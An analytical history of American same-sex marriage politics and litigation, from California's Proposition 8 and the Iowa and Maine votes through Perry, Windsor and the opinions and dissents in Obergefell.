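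On election night a different explanation spread, that Black voters were responsible for the result. The exit poll reported that 70% of Black voters had supported Proposition 8 and that they made up a tenth of the electorate. National Review wrote that if the ban passed, "it will be because of black and, to a lesser extent, Latino voters." ABC News's polling director, Gary Langer, quoted in Metro Weekly's *Divided & Conquered*, calculated that the vote would have been tied without Black voters. Many Black voters had turned out for Obama, and some gay activists bitterly blamed them for the measure's passage.

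The exit poll's estimate of Black support was very probably wrong. Exit pollsters interview people at a limited number of polling places, so they can easily misjudge a small group concentrated in certain neighborhoods. The political scientists Patrick Egan and Kenneth Sherrill combined a survey of 1,066 voters with precinct results from the five California counties with the most Black voters. They put Black support at 57% to 59%, Windy City Times reported. Party, ideology, age and churchgoing mattered much more than race, and over 70% of people who attended services weekly voted yes, according to Common Dreams (2009). Black Californians went to church more often than others, which largely accounted for the remaining difference, according to the abstract quoted in Good Authority's *Proposition 8 What Happened*. The gay rights organization that published the study had an interest in ending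 the quarrel, but precinct returns are a better guide here than an exit poll.

If 58% of Black voters voted yes and they made up a tenth of the electorate, Proposition 8 would have passed without them, with a little under 52% of the vote. Without white evangelicals, whom PRRI counts as 14% of voters, it would have failed with about 46%. The same method could be used to attribute the result to any group large enough to cover the margin, which is a good reason to distrust such calculations.

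Florida and Arizona adopted bans on same-sex marriage the day Proposition 8 passed. Florida requires 60% for a constitutional amendment, and its ban received 62%. Proposition 8 would have lost under that rule. *Obama to Blame?* (2011) found that Florida's ban would have cleared 60% even without Black voters. Arkansas voters barred unmarried couples from adopting children, with 57% in favor in the near-final count by Box Turtle Bulletin (2008).

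### *Strauss v. Horton* and the limits of an initiative

The day after the election, opponents of Proposition 8 filed three petitions asking the California Supreme Court to strike it down. They argued that citizens had no power to make this kind of change by initiative. They could not argue that the measure violated the state constitution's equality guarantee, because it was now part of that constitution.

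Californians can amend their constitution by initiative but cannot revise it that way, so Proposition 8 was valid only if it was an amendment. The distinction dates from 1849, when legislators could propose amendments but only a convention could propose a revision. Today a revision needs a convention or a two-thirds vote in both chambers before it goes to the public, and the legislature, which had twice passed same-sex marriage bills, was not going to propose Proposition 8.

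In earlier cases, the justices had asked how much of the text a measure changed and how deeply it altered the state's basic plan of government. In 1990 they had struck down part of an initiative that would have tied California judges to federal rulings on the rights of criminal defendants, because it took away a central part of the judges' job. Proposition 8 added only fourteen words, plainly too few to meet the first part of the test, so the couples relied on the second. They argued that protecting minorities from majorities was part of the basic plan, and that a bare majority could not make an exception to it.

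The California Supreme Court rejected that argument six to one in *Strauss v. Horton*, decided on May 26, 2009. George wrote that voters had often amended the constitution after a court had interpreted a right, and that nothing in it exempted the right to equal protection from such amendments. In 1972, for example, voters had restored the death penalty months after the court abolished it. The Massachusetts and Mississippi constitutions expressly shield certain rights from initiatives, but California's does not. George also rejected the attorney general's theory that voters could not take away "inalienable" rights without a compelling reason.

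Justice Carlos Moreno dissented. He thought that letting a majority suspend equal protection for one minority changed the guarantee itself, and that this altered the constitution's structure. His account of the purpose of equal protection is more convincing than the majority's, but precedent strongly supported George.

George also read the measure narrowly. He wrote that it took away the word "marriage" but left same-sex couples with every other right the 2008 ruling had recognized, including strict scrutiny of laws that disadvantaged them. He acknowledged that the word mattered, as he had explained a year earlier, but in effect told the losing side that their real complaint was with how easily Californians could change their constitution. Californians had amended it more than 500 times since 1879, while the federal constitution had 27 amendments.

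The justices agreed unanimously that the marriages of about 18,000 same-sex couples were still valid, because courts presume that a new law applies only to the future and Proposition 8 had no clear wording to the contrary. California would not license any more same-sex marriages. Only the federal constitution still limited what the state's voters could do, and two couples had already sued in federal court. Voters removed Proposition 8 from the state constitution in 2024.

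### Iowa's ruling

Seven weeks before *Strauss*, Iowa's supreme court had ruled for six same-sex couples after the Polk County recorder refused them marriage licences. The decision was unanimous, and it was the first such marriage ruling from a state high court that was not closely split over the remedy. Justice Mark Cady, a Republican governor's appointee, wrote the opinion.

In the Iowa Supreme Court's *Varnum v. Brien* (2009), Justice Mark Cady applied intermediate scrutiny, asking whether the ban on same-sex marriage substantially furthered an important public goal. The county offered five goals, and he rejected each justification. It argued that children do best with a married mother and father, but Cady noted that the law let child abusers and violent felons marry while excluding gay couples who wanted no children, and that other same-sex couples were already raising children. He wrote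 that the ban could increase births only if it led gay people to become heterosexual. The county gave no reason to think the ban made marriages between men and women more stable. Cady found the appeal to tradition circular, because the tradition was the exclusion that the couples were challenging. He also wrote that refusing to marry any other group, even "red-haired individuals", would save public money just as well.

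Cady then took up an objection the county had not raised. He wrote that sincere religious belief probably motivated many opponents of same-sex marriage, but that other believers held the opposite view just as sincerely, and government could not choose between them. The ruling applied to civil marriage, and every church could still define marriage as it liked.

Cady knew that most Iowans disagreed with the ruling. In a footnote, he cited a November 2008 Des Moines Register poll in which 28% supported same-sex marriage, 30% preferred civil unions and 32% opposed both. By this measure the ruling was further ahead of local opinion than *Goodridge* had been in Massachusetts. It also passed over civil unions, a compromise that most Iowans could probably have accepted. Cady answered that a statute that conflicts with the constitution is void, however popular it is.

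### Why Iowa's voters removed the justices and kept the ruling

Opponents in Iowa could not put an amendment straight on the ballot, as Californians had just done, because two successive legislatures had to approve it first. Democrats controlled both chambers in 2009, and the Senate majority leader, Michael Gronstal, refused to allow a vote. Same-sex couples began to marry on April 27.

Iowans could vote on the judges, however. Three of the seven justices, Chief Justice Marsha Ternus, Michael Streit and David Baker, faced retention elections in November 2010. Bob Vander Plaats, who had just lost the Republican primary for governor, led a campaign to remove them, and conservative groups in other states supplied much of its money. The justices chose not to raise money or campaign. All three lost, with about 45% voting to keep them. No Iowa justice had lost a retention vote since the state adopted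 the system in 1962.

Opponents of the justices' removal saw it as punishment for deciding a case honestly, and worried about its effect on the next unpopular defendant. Supporters answered that a retention election is pointless if voters may never remove a judge over a ruling. Iowa's constitution sets no test for voters to apply, so they were within their rights to remove the justices. The result is doubtful evidence that the public had turned against gay rights. In *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues attribute such episodes to organized leaders. The 45% who voted to keep the justices were a much larger share than the 28% who had supported same-sex marriage two years before. Even if opinion had moved quickly, some Iowans who disliked the ruling probably voted to keep the justices.

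The same ballot asked whether Iowa should hold a constitutional convention, a question that appears automatically every ten years. A convention was the only way to propose a marriage amendment without going through the legislature, where it needed the Senate's consent. About two-thirds of voters said no. Connecticut's voters had also rejected a convention in November 2008, a month after their supreme court legalized same-sex marriage by four votes to three. Conventions can reopen every part of a constitution, so many people may have voted no for reasons unrelated to marriage.

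Republicans won the governor's office and the Iowa House on the day the justices lost. In February 2011 the House passed a marriage amendment by 62 votes to 37. Gronstal, whose party held the Senate by two seats, again refused to bring it up. Republicans did not win the Senate until 2016, after *Obergefell*. The new governor replaced the three justices, but this did not reopen the case. In 2012 voters retained David Wiggins, a fourth member of the *Varnum* court, with about 54% of the vote.

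Iowa's opponents of same-sex marriage had good reason to feel cheated, since a single legislative leader kept an amendment from coming to a vote for years. His defenders could say that voters knew what he was doing and kept electing a Democratic Senate anyway. In November 2011, for instance, when same-sex couples had been marrying in the state for more than two years, the Democrat won a special election that decided control of the chamber.

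### Maine and Washington in 2009

Opponents could act faster in Maine, where a people's veto lets voters repeal a law by referendum. In May 2009 the legislature passed a same-sex marriage law and John Baldacci became the first governor to sign one without a court order. Because no court had been involved, opponents did not complain about judges. They gathered enough signatures to suspend the law before it took effect and hired Frank Schubert, the consultant who had managed the Proposition 8 campaign. He again ran advertisements about schools. On November 3, voters repealed the law by 300,848 votes to 267,828, or 53% to 47%.

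In Maine, elected legislators rather than judges approved same-sex marriage, after public hearings, and voters still overturned the law. That result is hard to reconcile with the view that voters in the 2000s objected mainly to judges. It also showed that voters could reject a same-sex marriage law even when it had been passed democratically.

On the same day and by the same margin, 53% to 47%, Washington State voters upheld a law that gave domestic partners all the state rights of marriage without the name. These opposite results fit the pattern of Arizona's votes in 2006 and 2008, since many voters in these years would accept almost all the rights of marriage for same-sex couples but not the word "marriage".

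### The votes of 2012

On May 8, 2012, North Carolina adopted a constitutional ban with 61% of the vote. The amendment recognized only marriage between a man and a woman as a domestic union, so it also barred civil unions. A state statute already banned same-sex marriage. Thom Tillis, the Republican speaker of the state House, had backed the amendment but told students that he expected voters to repeal it within twenty years. President Obama announced his support for same-sex marriage the day after the vote.

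Six months later four more states voted, and supporters of same-sex marriage won all of them.

| State | Question in November 2012 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Allow same-sex marriage (initiative) | Approved, 53% |
| Maryland | Keep the legislature's same-sex marriage law | Approved, 52% |
| Washington | Keep the legislature's same-sex marriage law | Approved, 54% |
| Minnesota | Ban same-sex marriage in the constitution | Rejected, 47% in favor |

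In Maryland and Washington, opponents of same-sex marriage had forced the vote by petition after legislators acted. In Maine, supporters put the question on the ballot themselves by initiative, which nobody had tried in any state before. Minnesota's Republican legislators had voted in 2011 to put the ban on the ballot. The state counts a blank ballot as a no, but even without the blanks, more people voted against the ban than for it.

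Lewis and Gossett had foreseen Minnesota's result. In 2011, they estimated support for same-sex marriage there at about 48% after dividing up the undecided, noted that it was rising, and predicted that the final vote would closely follow public support. Minnesota was the first state to reject a ban limited to marriage. Voters also gave Democrats control of the legislature, which legalized same-sex marriage in May 2013.

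Maryland, where Black voters were more than a quarter of the electorate, was another test of the argument about race. The NAACP had endorsed same-sex marriage in May, and in the exit poll just under half of the state's Black voters supported the law. The California experience is a reason to treat that figure with caution, but the law would have had much more trouble passing if 70% of Black voters had opposed it.

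### What the campaigns changed

After Proposition 8, groups such as Freedom to Marry and Third Way, a centrist research organization, began to study the voters they had lost. Most people told researchers that couples like themselves married for love and commitment, but when asked why gay couples wanted to marry, many cited rights and benefits or said they did not know. The movement's own advertising had encouraged the answer about rights and benefits by emphasizing hospital visits, tax rules and discrimination.

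The 2012 campaigns therefore talked about commitment. Their advertisements showed more families, and the speaker was often a parent, grandparent, minister or Republican who described changing his or her mind. This gave undecided viewers a way to change their own minds without admitting that they had been bigots. The campaigns also prepared answers to the school advertisements, which Schubert ran again, and had parents and teachers explain that children learn their values at home. In Maryland, Washington and Maine, the ballot measures stated that no clergy would have to perform a same-sex wedding.

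Fleischer also concluded that much of the late movement toward Proposition 8 came from parents with children at home, the audience for the advertisement about the princes. This seems to conflict with Lewis and Gossett's finding that support for same-sex marriage held steady throughout the campaign. Both can be true if the advertisements mostly reminded parents who already had doubts about same-sex marriage which way to vote.

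Nobody has shown that the new message won the 2012 votes. Between 2008 and May 2012, support for same-sex marriage rose by about ten points in Gallup's national polls. In Maine it rose by about six points between the two referendums, so the national trend could account for the whole gain. Maine's turnout was also much higher in 2012, a presidential year. Supporters heavily outspent their opponents in all four states, while in California the two sides had spent roughly the same. In Egan's study of 33 ballot measures on same-sex couples, campaigns had made little difference to the results. The message may well have kept some wavering supporters from being frightened off in the last weeks, and in Maryland that could have been enough to win the vote.

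Opinion in California had shifted too. In a 2010 PRRI poll, 51% said they would vote to allow same-sex marriage and 45% said they would vote to keep it illegal. Campaigners there did not try another ballot measure. Fleischer still thought they were a million votes short, and he set up a program in Los Angeles that sent volunteers to talk at length with people who had voted for Proposition 8.

In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green which claimed that a single conversation with a gay canvasser changed people's minds about same-sex marriage for months. The following May, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow showed that the data could not be genuine. Green asked for a retraction, and the journal withdrew the paper. Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment with the same canvassers in Miami, and in 2016 they reported that ten-minute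 conversations had reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. This is good evidence that the canvassing method, which grew out of the Proposition 8 defeat, can reduce prejudice, but the experiment did not test opinions about marriage.

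## The federal courts from the Proposition 8 trial to Obergefell, 2010 to 2015

Much of the gay rights movement opposed the federal suit against Proposition 8. Lambda Legal, the American Civil Liberties Union and several other groups warned publicly that it was too early, because a loss at the U.S. Supreme Court would set a precedent against same-sex couples in every state. Theodore Olson and David Boies, who had represented George W. Bush and Al Gore respectively in the 2000 election dispute, filed the suit anyway in May 2009.

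Their clients were Kristin Perry and Sandra Stier, who were raising four children in Berkeley, and Paul Katami and Jeffrey Zarrillo of Burbank. California's attorney general, Jerry Brown, conceded that Proposition 8 violated the federal constitution, and Governor Schwarzenegger took no position. The measure's sponsors stepped in to defend it.

### The trial in San Francisco

Judge Vaughn Walker thought the two sides disagreed about facts, so he held a trial in January 2010. His opinion in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) summarizes the testimony. Zarrillo said that when he and Katami went to a bank to open a joint account, the clerk asked whether it was for a business. Perry said she had loved a woman for ten years and had no word for the relationship. California's domestic partnerships already gave both couples nearly all the state rights of marriage, so their testimony was mostly about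 the word "marriage".

The couples called nine expert witnesses, including historians, psychologists and economists, and the sponsors called two. The sponsors had listed more but withdrew them, saying the witnesses feared for their safety if the trial was broadcast. The sponsors still did not call these witnesses after the Supreme Court blocked the broadcast in the first week.

The sponsors argued that sex between men and women can produce children, so the state has an interest in having it happen within stable marriages, but no such reason to encourage same-sex couples to marry. Before the trial, Walker had asked their lawyer how same-sex marriage would harm that interest. The lawyer said this was the wrong legal question and then, when pressed, "I don't know." In its trial brief, his side nevertheless promised to prove some twenty-three harmful consequences.

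The only witness on those harms was David Blankenhorn, who ran a research institute that promoted marriage. He feared that allowing same-sex couples to marry would weaken the institution and lead to more divorce and more births outside marriage. According to a University of Virginia research archive, he agreed under cross-examination that children of same-sex couples would be better off if their parents could marry. Walker gave his opinions almost no weight. In 2012 Blankenhorn announced that he now accepted same-sex marriage.

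Walker struck down Proposition 8 on August 4, holding that it denied the couples a fundamental right and equal protection, and failed even rational basis review. He wrote that voters' decisions "must find at least some support in evidence", according to the ABA Journal's *Judge's Gay-Marriage Ruling Could Box in Appeals Courts*. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge strikes down Prop. 8, allows gay marriage in California* reported that Schwarzenegger, whose office was a defendant, praised the ruling.

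The sponsors' lawyer had a stronger legal argument than the exchange suggests. Walker, like Marshall in *Goodridge*, demanded evidence that rational basis review does not normally require. That test also lets a state help one group without showing that helping another would do harm. But the sponsors had promised evidence and failed to produce it, so they were in a weak position if a higher court asked for more than speculation.

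After Walker retired, he disclosed that he had a long-term male partner, and the sponsors asked another judge to throw out the ruling. The judge refused. The sponsors had argued that same-sex marriage affected everyone's marriage, and by that reasoning a married heterosexual judge would also have had a stake in the case.

### Testing the claim of harm

Three years after the trial, Dinno and Whitney tested whether same-sex marriage had reduced opposite-sex marriage, as opponents had predicted, in *Same Sex Marriage and the Perceived Assault on Opposite Sex Marriage* (2013). They collected marriage figures for every state and the District of Columbia from 1989 to 2009, subtracted the same-sex marriages, and divided by the adult population. Each year's rate closely follows the last, which can create misleading correlations, so they modelled yearly changes and estimated immediate and long-run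 effects separately. They also tested for a rise in marriages, because some heterosexual couples had pledged not to marry until same-sex couples could.

They found that neither same-sex marriage nor civil unions had a significant effect in either direction. Their best estimate of the immediate effect of same-sex marriage was 0.1 more marriages between men and women per 1,000 adults, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 fewer to 2.7 more.

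Their numbers do not fully support their conclusion that same-sex marriage does not affect marriage between men and women. There were only about nine marriages per 1,000 adults in 2009, so the interval for the immediate effect includes a fall of a quarter. The interval for the long-run effect, from about 33 fewer to 26 more, is too wide to be useful. Only five states had allowed same-sex marriage by the end of the data, and only Massachusetts had done so for much more than a year. The study is evidence against predictions that marriage would collapse at once. The RAND researchers who later reviewed twenty years of evidence had a much firmer basis for saying that the predicted decline had not happened.

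### Who may defend a ballot measure

In February 2012 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Walker's result by two to one on a narrower ground, without deciding whether every state had to allow same-sex marriage. Judge Stephen Reinhardt relied on *Romer*, the 1996 Colorado case, and reasoned that a state needs a legitimate reason to take a right away from one group alone. California had let same-sex couples marry for four and a half months and then withdrawn only the name "marriage." Reinhardt thought such a change could express only disapproval.

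His reasoning suited a judge who wanted to rule for the couples without inviting the Supreme Court to settle the question for the whole country. Oddly, it also made a ban safer in a state that had never allowed same-sex marriage than in one that briefly had. If Californians had passed the same fourteen words a few months before their supreme court ruled, there would have been no right to take away, and Reinhardt's argument would have failed.

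The U.S. Supreme Court never reached that argument. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), Chief Justice John Roberts held that the sponsors had no standing to appeal. A party in federal court must have a concrete, personal injury at every stage of a case. Walker had ordered state officials to stop enforcing Proposition 8 but had not ordered the sponsors to do anything. The sponsors had a special role in getting the measure onto the ballot, but Roberts reasoned that once it passed, their interest in it was the same as any other Californian's. California's supreme court had said that sponsors could speak for the state when officials would not, but Roberts replied that federal law decides who can appear in federal court.

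The five-to-four vote did not follow the usual ideological lines. Scalia, Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan joined Roberts. Kennedy dissented with Thomas, Alito and Sotomayor, arguing that initiatives exist to let people act when their officials disagree with them. He wrote that if those officials can end the case by declining to appeal, they regain the veto the initiative was supposed to remove.

I think

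 of all the objections to the way Proposition 8 ended, Kennedy's is the hardest to answer, and it does not depend on any view of marriage. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013) warned that the ruling endangered initiatives in California and 26 other states. Legal experts told Broady (2013), in *Prop 8 Standing Ruling Shakes Up Citizen Lawmaking*, that it would put some trial judges' decisions beyond appeal. This is what happened in California. The Supreme Court wiped out Reinhardt's opinion, leaving Walker's order in force, so a single trial judge had the last word on a measure that seven million people had voted for. Perry and Stier married two days later.

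### *Windsor* and the rulings it set off

On the same day, the justices struck down section 3 of the Defense of Marriage Act. Edith Windsor and Thea Spyer, New Yorkers who had been together for more than forty years, had married in Toronto in 2007. When Spyer died in 2009, Windsor had to pay $363,053 in federal estate tax that a man's widow would not have owed. The Obama administration agreed with Windsor and had stopped defending the Act, but it refused to refund the money, so there was still a legal dispute for the Court to decide. California's officials could have preserved one in the Proposition 8 case by appealing.

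Kennedy wrote for a majority of five in *United States v. Windsor*. He stressed that states had always defined marriage and that Congress had departed from this practice to treat some state-recognized marriages worse than others. He also wrote that the Defense of Marriage Act demeaned the couples and humiliated their children. Roberts, in dissent, emphasized Kennedy's point about the states' role in defining marriage, which seemed to protect state bans. Scalia, who also dissented, did not believe that the majority would leave those bans in place. To make his case, he changed a few words in passages from Kennedy's opinion so that they argued against state bans.

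Lower-court judges soon used Scalia's dissent. In December 2013 Judge Robert Shelby struck down Utah's 2004 ban, saying he agreed with Scalia about what *Windsor* implied. More than a thousand couples married there before the Supreme Court put the ruling on hold. Federal trial judges appointed by presidents of both parties then ruled against bans in one state after another. None upheld a ban until September 2014, when Martin Feldman did so in Louisiana.

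In Oregon and Pennsylvania, state officials accepted the trial judges' rulings in May 2014, so the rulings stood, as California's had. Campaigners in Oregon had been gathering signatures for a November vote to repeal the state's ban, and they dropped the effort after the ruling. Their opponents could fairly say that a judge had cut short a democratic campaign that was going well.

In the summer of 2014, three federal appeals courts ruled for same-sex couples. The losing states asked the Supreme Court to hear their cases, and so did many of the couples, who wanted a national ruling. On October 6, the justices declined all the petitions without giving a reason. A few weeks earlier, Ginsburg had told an audience in Minnesota that there was no urgency while the appeals courts agreed with one another.

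The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the appeals in October 2014 changed marriage law faster than any opinion had. It ended the cases in Utah, Oklahoma, Virginia, Indiana and Wisconsin, and left in place appeals court rulings that bound six more states in the same circuits. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the bans in Idaho and Nevada the next day. The number of states allowing same-sex marriage rose from 19 at the start of October to 35 by late November. In most of the 16 new states, voters had written bans into their constitutions, and only lower courts had explained to citizens why those bans were struck down.

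### Sutton's case for waiting

On November 6 the Sixth Circuit broke the pattern by upholding, two to one, the bans of Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee in *DeBoer v. Snyder*. Judge Jeffrey Sutton began the majority opinion by granting that American law would allow gay couples to marry, and that the only open questions were when and how.

Sutton first held that *Baker v. Nelson*, the Supreme Court's one-line order of 1972, still bound lower courts because the Court had never overruled it. He then held that the bans passed rational basis review, accepting the procreation argument that Walker had rejected. He also thought voters could rationally wait for more evidence before changing such an old institution, since Massachusetts had allowed same-sex marriage for only ten years.

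He also denied that the votes of 2004 and 2006 proved hostility. Voters had put into their constitutions a definition of marriage that had always been the law in their states, and many did so because they had seen a Massachusetts court change it. He thought gay and straight citizens would do better to settle the question as neighbors than as opponents in a lawsuit.

Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey answered that his opinion treated the couples as abstractions. She compared it to a good TED talk or an introductory lecture in political philosophy, and thought it avoided the question before the court, whether the bans violated the Constitution. Her criticism is fair of the last part of his opinion but less so of the rest, where he did apply the ordinary test. But like the defenders of the ban in *Goodridge*, he did not explain what a state gains by refusing to let same-sex couples marry.

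His ruling also created the disagreement among appeals courts that Ginsburg had said was missing. In January 2015 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the four states' cases.

### Kennedy's opinion in *Obergefell*

James Obergefell, for whom the case is named, had been with John Arthur for two decades when Arthur developed ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. In 2013 they flew from Ohio to Maryland and married inside a medical plane on the runway in Baltimore, because Arthur could hardly be moved. He died three months later, and Ohio would not list Obergefell as the surviving spouse on the death certificate. April DeBoer and Jayne Rowse, two Michigan nurses, were raising three adopted children, but Michigan let each child have only one of them as a legal parent.

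Kennedy wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), joined by Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. The Fourteenth Amendment says that no state may take away a person's liberty without "due process of law", and the Court had long read the word liberty to include a right to marry. It had used that right to strike down bans on interracial marriage and on marriage by prisoners and by fathers who owed child support. Kennedy conceded that these cases had assumed a couple was a man and a woman. He asked why the Court had considered marriage important enough to protect.

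He found four reasons:

- Choosing a spouse is among the most personal decisions anyone makes.
- Marriage supports a commitment between two people unlike any other.
- It protects children and gives their families stability.
- The law has made it a foundation of social life, with benefits from tax to hospital visits attached.

In Obergefell, Justice Kennedy concluded that the reasons for treating marriage as a fundamental right applied equally to same-sex couples. He used the states' argument about children against the bans. Hundreds of thousands of children already had same-sex parents, he wrote, and the bans left them with fewer protections and a sense that their families were worth less.

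The states replied that there had historically been no right to same-sex marriage. They relied on *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), an assisted suicide case in which the Court had said judges must describe a claimed right narrowly and look for it in the nation's history. Kennedy answered that the Court in *Loving* had not asked whether there was a right to interracial marriage. He reasoned that if past practice defined who held a right, a group that had been denied the right could never claim it.

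Kennedy also concluded that laws giving every benefit of marriage to some couples and none to others, against a long history of disapproval of same-sex relationships, violated the guarantee of equal protection. He did not say whether he was applying rational basis, strict scrutiny or anything in between. The opinion left open which test applies to laws that disadvantage gay people, a question lawyers had argued over for more than twenty years.

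Kennedy wrote that many opponents of same-sex marriage acted on "decent and honorable religious or philosophical premises", and that they remained free to argue and teach their view but could not write it into law.

### The four dissents

Roberts, Scalia, Thomas and Samuel Alito each wrote a dissent. Roberts read his from the bench, the first time he had done so with a dissent. He said there were strong policy arguments for same-sex marriage and that he begrudged nobody their celebration. But he objected that the constitution did not settle whether same-sex couples had a right to marry, so judges had no authority to decide the matter.

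In his *Obergefell* dissent, Chief Justice Roberts argued that every society until about 2001 had understood marriage as the union of a man and a woman, because children need both parents to stay together. He said the earlier cases had removed barriers to marriage without changing that definition. Ending the ban on interracial marriage, he wrote, did not change what marriage was any more than integrating schools changed what a school was. He compared Kennedy's method to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the justices struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of liberty. Most lawyers now regard *Lochner* as a classic case of judges enforcing their own opinions.

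Roberts also objected that if dignity and the welfare of children entitled same-sex couples to marry, as Kennedy reasoned, he saw no reason why they would not entitle three people to marry. There may be good answers that Kennedy did not give, such as the difficulty of dividing one spouse's legal powers among several people, or the history of women's subordination in plural marriages.

The last part of Roberts's dissent concerns democracy. Eleven states and the District of Columbia had changed their laws through legislators or voters within six years. People were thinking hard about the question and some were changing their minds, he wrote, but "five lawyers" had "closed the debate". He argued that a loss in court, unlike a lost vote, leaves citizens without the consolation of having had their say and being able to try again. He thought the winners had also lost the chance to win the "true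 acceptance that comes from persuading their fellow citizens". In support he quoted Ginsburg, who had written in 1985 that the Court's abortion ruling seemed to have provoked conflict when the political process was already moving.

Scalia joined Roberts's dissent and wrote a far angrier one of his own. He wrote that when the Fourteenth Amendment was ratified in 1868, every state limited marriage to a man and a woman, and nobody doubted that they could. He also argued that the justices did not represent the country. All nine had studied law at Harvard or Yale, four came from New York City, and none was an evangelical or other Protestant. He wrote that this would not matter if they were interpreting law, but that it mattered a great deal if they were making policy for 320 million people.

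Thomas argued that liberty in the constitution means freedom from government interference. The couples could live together, hold ceremonies and raise children, so in his view the states had only withheld a benefit. He distinguished *Loving* because Virginia had prosecuted the couple in that case. By this reasoning, the due process clause would also allow a state to deny licences to interracial couples if it did not prosecute them, and only the equal protection clause would forbid it. Thomas added that 35 states had put the definition of marriage to their voters, and that 32 of them had kept the traditional one.

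Alito warned that people would use the ruling to treat anyone who held the older view of marriage as a bigot. Roberts shared that worry. He pointed out that legislatures and voters who adopted same-sex marriage had always included protections for religious objectors, and that a court could not write such protections.

### How the states stood on June 25, 2015

The day before the ruling, same-sex couples could marry in 36 states and the District of Columbia. The appendices to *Obergefell* list the statutes and the cases, and sorting the states by what first brought lasting same-sex marriage there gives this count:

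| Route | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature alone | Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New York, Rhode Island, Vermont | 8 |
| Legislature, then upheld by voters | Maryland, Washington | 2 |
| Voters' initiative | Maine | 1 |
| State courts | Connecticut, Iowa, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New Mexico | 5 |
| Federal courts | Alaska, Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Montana, Nevada, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Utah, Virginia, West Virginia, Wisconsin, Wyoming | 20 |
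| Not available statewide | Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas | 14 |

The press often counted 37 states with same-sex marriage because it included Alabama. A federal judge had struck down that state's ban in January 2015, but in March the state's supreme court told local judges to stop issuing licences to same-sex couples. In Missouri, same-sex couples could marry in St. Louis and a few other places. Some Kansas officials were still resisting.

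Both sides in *Obergefell* could use these figures. Supporters of same-sex marriage won democratically in all eleven of Roberts's states between 2009 and 2013. But voters had written bans into the constitutions of sixteen of the twenty states in the federal row and all fourteen in the last row, so legislators in those thirty states could not have legalized same-sex marriage by ordinary statute. By 2014, supporters had won in most of the states where a statute was enough.

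### A national majority and local ones

By the time of *Obergefell*, about 60% of Americans supported same-sex marriage in Gallup's polling, so the decision matched majority opinion nationally. Support varied widely by state. In PRRI's 2014 interviews, it was roughly three-quarters in New Hampshire and roughly a third in Mississippi and Alabama. By most estimates, less than half of adults were in favor in about a third of the states, mainly in the South. Of the four states in the case, Ohio and Michigan generally had more supporters than opponents in surveys, while opponents were clearly ahead in Kentucky and Tennessee.

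State estimates rely on small samples or statistical models and cover adults rather than voters, so the number of states on each side of 50% is uncertain. Still, the ruling clearly overrode current majorities in a good part of the South. In Ohio and Michigan, it overrode majorities from 2004 that had probably disappeared.

A national majority supported same-sex marriage, but in 2014 more Americans told PRRI that states should decide the issue than said there should be one national answer. A person in Ohio could therefore support same-sex marriage and still agree with Roberts.

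### Who should decide

Jeremy Waldron had made the most careful philosophical version of the dissenters' case nine years earlier, in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*. He imagines a country with a working legislature, honest courts and a general respect for rights, whose citizens disagree in good faith about what those rights require. In such a country, saying that marriage is a right does not establish who should settle the disagreement, because rights are what people disagree about.

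Waldron sees no general reason to expect better answers from judges than from legislators, since judges have to spend much of their effort on texts and precedents while legislators can argue about the moral question directly. An elected legislature also gives each citizen something close to an equal say. A court decides by majority vote too, but only the judges vote. *Obergefell* was decided five to four, and that count did not measure whether the majority's reasons were better than Roberts's.

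This argument is powerful against a court that overrules a legislature like New York's. It fits the bans less well, because Waldron was defending legislatures, and the state amendments had barred legislators from allowing same-sex marriage. In Ohio, leaving the matter to the political process meant keeping the ban voters had passed in 2004 until another statewide vote overturned it. Citizens could propose such a vote in Ohio and Michigan, but in Kentucky and Tennessee it would first have required large legislative majorities. The couples made this point in their brief. Thomas replied that they were asking for something even less democratic, a national rule that no state's voters could ever change. He was right about that, and it remains the ruling's most serious drawback.

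Waldron accepts that his argument is weaker where a majority is prejudiced against an isolated minority, the case that footnote 4 and Ely describe. He adds that losing a vote is not in itself oppression, and that both sides of a dispute about a minority's rights usually include many people outside that minority. Most supporters of same-sex marriage in 2015 were heterosexual, which is evidence that gay Americans were no longer isolated, at least nationally, and so needed judges less than in 2003. But this broad support also weakens the complaint that judges were defying the people. The case for judicial protection and the complaint against it both weakened as opinion shifted, but they kept most of their force in Mississippi, where gay couples had few allies and most people opposed same-sex marriage.

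Kennedy replied that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to a vote", quoting a 1943 case about Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag. Roberts would not have disputed that, but he denied that the constitution contained a right to same-sex marriage. Whether it does depends on how broadly the right is described. Kennedy's broad description does little to stop judges from finding any right they admire, while Roberts's narrow one allows the past exclusion of a group to justify continuing it. A ruling based mainly on equal protection would have been easier to defend, because the court would have had to ask only whether the states had a good enough reason to treat same-sex and opposite-sex couples differently.

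The couples could also argue that delay would harm them. In 1986 the Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law, a cautious decision that seemed to respect democracy, and the justices took seventeen years to overrule it. Kennedy wrote that people had suffered in the meantime and that overruling the case did not undo the harm. By a rough calculation, if support for same-sex marriage in a state like Mississippi had risen from a third at the pace of the two national polling series since 2004, it would have reached half in six to ten years, and a repeal campaign would have had to follow. By then DeBoer and Rowse's children would have been well on the way to growing up, and no later vote could have changed what Arthur's death certificate said when he was buried.

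Roberts had suggested that the Court might look differently at suits over particular benefits, such as hospital visits or death certificates. That would have met some of the most urgent needs and left the definition of marriage to voters. Kennedy objected that it would have meant years of separate lawsuits while couples went without other benefits. Many of the state bans also barred civil unions, the usual compromise elsewhere, so legislators in those states could not have provided those benefits through civil unions.

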